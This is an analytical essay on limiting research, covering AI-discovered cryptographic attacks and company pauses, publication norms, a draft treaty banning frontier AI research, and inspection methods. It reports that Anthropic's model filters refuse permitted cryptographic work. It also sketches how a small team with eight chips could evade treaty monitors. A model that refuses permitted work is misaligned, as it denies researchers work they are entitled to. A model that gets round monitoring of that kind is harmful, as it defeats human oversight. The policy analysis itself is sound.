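Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, takes a more moderate position. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports closer coordination with security agencies and calls responsible disclosure essential, especially when defenders need time to prepare. But she opposes slowing discovery itself, because she argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in encryption, though her argument is standard among cryptographers.

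Grubbs is far more alarmed and fears that the NSA could strangle independent research in cryptography in the name of AI safety. He expects big companies such as Google to negotiate exceptions while start-ups and independent researchers go without. In the longer term, he thinks, some American cryptographers would move to Europe, others would do increasingly secret work inside AI companies, and promising foreign students would study elsewhere.

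Evidence from older restrictions supports part of this. Small firms did lose most from patent secrecy in the Second World War. But scientists didn't leave the field in large numbers after the pathogen rules of 2002, despite similar warnings. Cryptographers might leave more readily, since they need little equipment, but they could also stay where they are and use an open-weight model. That would reduce the damage to their research but also make the restriction less useful, because an attacker could do the same.

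Requiring clearances could cause more serious losses. AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and one of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could lose the right to read their own work if it were classified. CIRG's members come from three continents. A strict clearance rule would exclude some of the people best able to judge whether an AI's attack is real.

Industry isn't united behind Altman and Smith. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry heavyweights and independent experts think controls on research would harm national security. Much of the disagreement is about three practical claims.

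### Will foreign laboratories find the same weaknesses?

Soghoian thinks the NSA's effort will fail because foreign AI companies are free to do the research that Americans can't. As he puts it, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He is probably right about that, but the restrictions only need to delay the discovery until people have replaced the weak methods.

The length of the delay is very uncertain. The rediscovery model described earlier used two rates, one based on software flaws before AI and one ten times higher. The chance that somebody else makes the discovery in the 207 days from 5 December to the end of June is about 3% at the lower rate and 28% at the higher one. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have a fair chance of finishing their own migration first. For an organisation that needs five years to migrate, the chance that somebody else makes the discovery first is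 25% or 94%.

Mathematical weaknesses may not be rediscovered at the same rate as software flaws, and the best evidence would be the companies' experience. They say they made their discoveries separately, but not whether they found the same weaknesses. If they found the same ones six months apart, that single case would suggest a rate of about two rediscoveries a year, and a 68% chance of another before the end of June. Withholding the dates may have kept useful information from rivals, but it has also prevented defenders from making this estimate.

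Several things should make rediscovery easier. Every capable laboratory learned from the warning of 2 December that there was something to find, and the report about elliptic curves suggested where to look. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. But if VandeHei is right that breaking encryption would require a lot of computing power, a laboratory with fewer chips could take much longer than 90 days.

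A pause also uses up whatever lead the Americans have. According to the same source, Anthropic has already lost nearly two months to the pause, about two thirds of 90 days. The true loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic's models presumably kept improving in the meantime, and a better model might make up the time quickly once work resumes. Still, a foreign laboratory that never paused could use those two months to look for attacks that no American company has found or warned anybody about.

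### Do the restrictions protect systems during migration?

Whether restricting information helps depends on the restriction. Withholding a known attack almost certainly helps. Anyone who still uses the weak method is safer while fewer people can exploit it. Switching to a stronger method can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, but keeping the attack secret gives those messages time to become less sensitive.

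Banning customers from developing attacks helps less. The ban protects against people who have access to a leading model but no equally good alternative, such as criminals with money but little mathematical training. Governments with their own models can ignore it. It will also become less useful as open-weight models improve, before many of the systems it protects have been replaced.

A pause in the companies' own research is the hardest to justify on these grounds. It leaves less for a spy to steal, which helps if the companies can't guard their findings. But the weaknesses exist whether or not an American company looks for them. If a method that people plan to keep using has another weakness, they need to know before they choose their replacements.

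Anthropic's ban can also hinder the migration itself. Grubbs argues that engineers need AI to understand what an attack implies, identify vulnerable systems and compare possible replacements. The ban still lets customers do much of the routine work, such as updating their code and removing old ciphers. It affects the much smaller number of people who have to decide what everyone else should migrate to. But if their decisions are slower or worse, millions of routine upgrades could suffer.

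### Do they also block better replacements?

Anthropic concedes that the filters may block work on new cryptographic designs and related mathematics, such as number theory and computational complexity theory. This is the strongest evidence opponents have. Such blocking is hard to avoid because an honest designer has to try to break their own cipher, and so asks many of the same questions as an attacker.

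The two kinds of work can be closely connected. The lattice papers contain both an attack on structured lattices and results that strengthen the theoretical basis for unstructured ones. CIRG regards the latter results, together with Anthropic's failure to find better attacks on unstructured lattices, as meaningful evidence that systems built on unstructured lattices are secure. Such systems are less efficient, but they are an obvious alternative if the structured kind ever fails. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes the damage to the two standards as slight, so the public got useful guidance about alternatives with little loss of security.

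CIRG also used AI models, which it doesn't name, to improve the attack, because it needed the best available version to estimate what an attacker would have to spend. Anthropic's policy now forbids improving attacks on post-quantum standards, so a reviewer who tried to repeat this check with one of Anthropic's leading models would probably get a refusal.

The problem is more pressing because CIRG wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more systems based on varied mathematics, so that the world doesn't depend on a single idea. Researchers will need to attack each new candidate before anyone relies on it, as Anthropic did with HAWK. Safeguards on Anthropic's models might prevent a university group from using them for this work. Anthropic's own researchers might still be able to do it, though the joint statement promises tighter safeguards on internal models too.

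The ban could be narrower and still serve its main purpose. Anthropic could let vetted cryptographers attack candidate standards that no real system uses yet, while still blocking work on methods now in use. Some attacks on a candidate would also apply to a deployed system, particularly when both use the same kind of lattice, so someone would have to review the results before publication. That would be slow and imperfect, but it would preserve the tests that new standards need most.

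### Goldwasser and the joint statement

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In the next sentences, they announce that they have restricted access to their findings, won't publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

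Most of this is consistent with what Goldwasser wrote. Under her distinction between disclosure and discovery, a company may protect a dangerous method from theft and withhold it while defenders prepare. The citation also follows a passage defending the companies' tests of their models' capabilities. Reuters saw the statement as a hint of tension with the government, and on that reading the companies were quoting her to argue that their research should continue.

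The safeguards on their models are harder to reconcile with her view, because they slow discovery. The companies could reasonably argue that an anonymous customer breaking widely used cryptography isn't doing legitimate research, but Anthropic's filters also apply to known experts and, by its own admission, to work that its policy permits. If Reuters' sources are right, both companies had also paused their own research before signing a statement that warned against slowing it down.

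## Restrictions on research into AI itself

While AI companies reportedly paused their cryptography research in late 2026, their models presumably kept improving because research into AI itself continued. Finding the attack on HAWK didn't make Claude better at finding attacks, but a better training method would make it better at finding both attacks and further training methods. AI research is therefore the most direct case of the feedback described earlier, whether or not it passes the threshold for runaway growth.

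Secrecy also achieves less in AI research. If a company keeps an attack on a cipher secret, it normally doesn't use the attack, which therefore harms nobody for a while. But AI companies normally use their secret training methods to build their next models, so secrecy slows their rivals while the feedback inside each company continues. Slowing that feedback would require limits on the research itself, which some proposals would impose.

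### Publication norms from 2018 to 2021

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Scher works, made most of its research secret by default in 2018. Its *2018 Update* (2018) explains that a result would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release it, usually for a specific safety benefit.

MIRI works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It feared that a deep insight into alignment might also show others how to build more powerful systems. Researchers who worried about this had begun to avoid promising ideas, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. MIRI was also in a hurry, and keeping its work private saved the time needed to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders. The drawback was that outsiders could no longer judge most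 of the work.

In February 2019, OpenAI began a gradual release of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It released the smallest version first because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), it released four sizes over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, reports minimal evidence of misuse, which helped persuade the company to release the largest versions. We can't tell from a single release whether the delay gave people time to prepare or GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

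A staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased material secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the parameters later, but they leaked after 12 days.

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations to the whole field, most of which call for more disclosure. Researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it used, and make a habit of discussing possible harms. Research leaders should consider consequences earlier and commend people who identify bad ones. Conferences and journals should make consequences part of peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

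Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and academics, also explained why it is hard for AI research to copy coordinated disclosure from software security. If somebody invents a way to make realistic fake videos, the weakness is in human vision, so there is no software maker to notify and no patch to wait for before publishing.

### What leading laboratories withhold now

For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. This changed after ChatGPT showed how much money AI could make. In February 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that top AI companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and sometimes to stop publishing. Google DeepMind later introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, according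 to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026). *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, notes that Anthropic had said in 2023 that it rarely published work on capabilities because it didn't want to speed up AI progress.

The leading companies still publish a lot about what their models can do, including safety tests and results such as the HAWK attack. They reveal much less about how they make the models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes an index that scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, but the criteria also changed. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and how the models affect society. Partnership on AI had wanted every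 paper to report computing power.

IBM scored 95 and was the only company to give outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data. This shows that fuller disclosure is possible, though IBM has less to lose because it isn't competing to build the most powerful model. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, scored in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that such companies want to avoid the lowest ranks but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Releasing a model's parameters doesn't necessarily reveal how the developer made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have all released open-weight models, but Stanford HAI calls all three companies quite opaque.

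More than half of private AI companies worth over $1 billion have never led a research paper, according to a July 2026 article in *Science* that the blog Roughly Daily quotes. But many of them presumably sell products built on other companies' models, so the figure is weak evidence about the leading laboratories.

### Telling commercial secrecy from safety secrecy

Partnership on AI warned that a company might protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". Outsiders can rarely tell a company's motive from a single decision to withhold research, because a new training method is both valuable to competitors and potentially dangerous to spread. For example, when Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, it said the evidence could help other AI developers. That would be an equally good reason to withhold it whether a company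 was worried about safety or profits.

Cases where safety and commercial advantage would lead to different decisions are more informative. Ten of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact, such as energy and water use. Safety is a poor explanation, because these figures would not help anyone build a dangerous model, but a rival might learn something about the size of a training run from its energy use. According to techxpgaming's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research to give Google an edge* (2025), three former DeepMind researchers told the *Financial Times* that the company was also reluctant to share papers that made its Gemini model look worse than others. A policy meant to protect the public would favor disclosing evidence of a product's flaws.

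The length of an embargo is another clue to its purpose. Six months suits a company protecting a commercial lead, which loses value as competitors catch up. An embargo for safety would more naturally last until a particular protective task was finished. A company could also show that it was serious about safety by giving up something valuable, for example by sharing a withheld safety technique with its rivals for free.

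Wasil and colleagues propose that laboratories set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams, and store time-stamped copies of withheld findings in private repositories. The time stamps would let researchers claim credit later, which would remove one of the main reasons Joliot's team had for publishing. But a board of employees is unlikely to convince a sceptic. An outside auditor would learn much more if allowed to read a sample of the withheld papers and the reasons recorded at the time.

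Commercial secrecy is also fairly leaky, because researchers who change jobs can take unpublished ideas to competitors. Fortune cites data from Zeki, a firm that tracks AI talent, showing that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. That probably isn't the main explanation, since Anthropic, the most common destination, had itself said it rarely published such work.

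### A draft treaty to ban some AI research

In November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made proposals for pacing AI development, mostly concerning how companies train and use stronger models. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by researchers at MIRI, would also restrict research. It would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, that aims to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until this can be done safely, which might take decades.

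The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Limiting computing power alone wouldn't work for long, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. The draft requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, a type widely used for AI, to be in a monitored facility. If 16 chips were the right limit today, the equivalent limit would be about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

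Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

The draft restricts research that would "materially advance" work towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or cut the computing power it needs
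- methods of training a model across many scattered computers, or of evading the limits on training
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities. That condition is hard to apply in advance. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on translation, so it could have looked like research on a specific application.

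An international technical body would divide restricted research into controlled work, which governments monitor, and prohibited work, which they must prevent, and could revise the categories as the field changed. Governments would have to stop people from publishing, teaching, funding, supervising or hosting prohibited research. The list is long partly to prevent people from evading the ban by splitting a project between countries. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

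Cutting funding is much easier than banning publication. A government can stop paying for a line of research, though this wouldn't affect a company that spends its own money. In the United States, a ban on publication would face the constitutional test described earlier, even though the born-secret rule gives it a precedent of sorts. Mark and Scher expect academic research to be firmly protected, while courts might treat commercial research as less protected speech. That would suit the treaty's aims, since the leading laboratories are companies.

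Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They also call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary in this case. Their argument depends heavily on their view that superintelligence built with current methods could well kill everyone. Someone who thinks the risk is small, or that companies can solve the problem as they go, has little reason to accept such a drastic treaty.

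### How inspectors could check compliance

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments check that others were obeying such a treaty. The paper considers three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project, a known AI company, and a rogue academic or small group. The main measures would catch different people:

| Measure | What it might detect | Main weakness |
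|---|---|---|
| Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | Secret projects | Somebody inside must be willing to talk |
| Intelligence gathering | Secret projects, through hiring, chip rentals or messages | AI research needs few chips, so it leaves little physical trace |
| Interviews and lie detectors | Researchers who carried on after the ban | Scientists haven't shown that lie detectors are reliable |
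| AI review of companies' code | Banned experiments at known companies | Inspectors must be sure that the AI sees all the code and judges it well |
| Review of training runs | New algorithms on monitored computers | Misses training in secret data centres |
| Monitoring what AI models are doing | AI systems that carry out banned research | Must cover nearly all relevant chips, and users can disguise their work |
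| Tests of new models | Unexplained jumps in ability | Gives grounds for investigation, not proof |
| Signed statements from employees | Violations at companies whose staff are honest | Useless against a highly competent cheat |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects, and automated checks best at monitoring known companies. Whistleblowing has a good precedent in finance, where the American regulator gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The precedent for international inspection is less encouraging, because no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country.

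The hardest problem for the treaty is a secret data centre. At present a secret project also needs skilled people, and only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world can do this research. Inspectors could keep in touch with many of them. Governments could also offer them other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. If AI systems take over the research, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Inspectors would then lose their best source of information, which is researchers who might report a secret project in return for a reward.

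A ban might work even if inspectors missed many violations. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort to 1–10% of its former level, but calls this figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, a gain that now takes one year would take 20 years at 5% of the effort. However, Scher's guess depends on people doing most of the work. A few determined violators with many AI agents could replace much of the lost effort.

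### A team with eight chips

Suppose three engineers leave an AI company after the treaty takes effect and keep working on a better training algorithm. They buy eight H100 chips, which cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices, and put them in a rented office.

Eight H100 chips are enough for a lot of useful research. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or with about 10^21 operations in total. At half its top speed, an H100 performs roughly 5 × 10^14 operations a second, so a team with eight of them could complete 10^21 in about three days. Eight chips is half the number that the treaty allows outside monitored facilities, and 10^21 operations is a tenth of the total at which monitoring of training begins.

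The chip inspectors would therefore have no reason to visit. Code review wouldn't help because the team isn't a registered organisation, and reviewers would have no paper to stop unless the engineers tried to publish. If their old employer had told the authorities that they had left, an interviewer could ask what they were doing now. Otherwise the best hope would be that one of them talked. If each member of a secret project independently has a 5% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that somebody does is 14% for a team of three and almost 100% for a project of 300. For a single engineer working with AI agents, it would be 5%.

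The team would become easier to catch when it tried to use its discovery. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the team would need a much bigger computer to test its own. If it rented time on a monitored cluster, inspectors reviewing the training code might notice an unfamiliar method. The treaty could therefore stop people from applying an idea at scale, even though it couldn't stop them from discovering it.

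But the engineers could give the idea to somebody with a secret data centre. A large collection of chips needs a building and a power supply, and is hard to move unnoticed. An algorithm may fit on one page, and the engineers could remember it, so inspectors could confiscate all eight chips without recovering the idea.

### Objections to secrecy and bans

Company secrecy can hide dangerous progress from the public. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with people who work on AI about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected a public release. The sample is tiny, but it is reasonable to worry that a company could be several steps ahead of anything outsiders had seen.

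Companies can reveal what a model can do without revealing how they made it. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving gave the public important information, though the redactions made it hard to check. A treaty wouldn't necessarily inform the public better, because its inspectors would report to a council of governments and keep as much sensitive information confidential as they could.

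Withholding papers also slows safety research, since outsiders can't find flaws in methods they haven't seen. Wasil and colleagues accept this drawback and suggest giving trusted safety researchers access. Like other forms of selective disclosure, this would miss useful critics whom nobody thought to invite.

Company secrecy and bans on research both concentrate power. If only a few companies know how to build the best models, everybody else depends on their good behaviour. A ban would give the American and Chinese governments extensive new powers over researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. But they argue that superintelligence would be worse, because between one and ten people might control it, and that a ban would prevent this. Their argument supports a ban but doesn't defend company secrecy.

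Critics also fear that secrecy intensifies the race to build powerful AI. A company that can't see its rivals' progress may assume the worst, much as Flerov inferred a bomb project from missing papers, and cut corners. Wasil and colleagues expect the opposite, because secrecy leaves fewer groups able to compete. They argue that 20 laboratories within three months of each other would be under more pressure than a few with a clear lead, and that sharing methods with everyone disproportionately helps incautious laboratories. Both effects seem real. If laboratories revealed what their systems can do but not how they were built, rivals would have less to guess at and no help catching up, though a laboratory might still hurry if it learned that a rival was ahead.

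The computer scientist Emma Pierson raises a more basic objection in the *Science* article that Roughly Daily quotes. She argues that AI research risks accelerating the development of dangerous models whether researchers publish it or keep it secret. This is true of a company that uses the research it withholds. Secrecy may still lengthen the company's lead, but that makes the world safer only if the company uses some of the lead to work on safety.

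### Sharing safety findings while withholding capability findings

The obvious compromise is to publish research that makes AI safer and withhold research that makes it more powerful. MIRI offers one analogy suggesting that this can work and another suggesting that it can't.

Interval arithmetic uses upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so the user knows how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster. If safety findings similarly help make AI more trustworthy but not more powerful, laboratories can publish them freely, because a developer who cares only about power gains nothing from them. Plausible examples are a test that detects when a model is lying and a report that a common safeguard fails.

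Supporters of restriction use probability theory as an analogy. Probability theory alone can't classify photographs of cats, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. An insight into how AI systems form goals might likewise help somebody build a stronger system five or ten years later. MIRI called alignment and capabilities work "close enough neighbors" that researchers should treat many insights as risky until shown otherwise.

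Reinforcement learning from human feedback supports this view. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety researchers did much of the early work, and the method then helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use. A rule that allowed laboratories to publish safety findings would have allowed them to publish this method.

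Still, the example is a training method, where the overlap is probably greatest. More reliable models are more useful, so almost any technique that makes models follow instructions better will interest even a developer who doesn't care about safety. Findings about how existing models behave are easier to separate. They can help a company understand and fix its model's failures, but they rarely show how to build a stronger model from scratch.

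A workable policy would therefore publish measurements, failures and incidents by default, and review new training methods case by case even when their purpose is safety. The review should include someone from outside the company, since its own staff have a commercial reason to call a valuable method dangerous. Some harmful insights would still get out, but withholding everything that might conceivably help a developer would also deny outsiders most of what they need to judge whether the company's models are safe.
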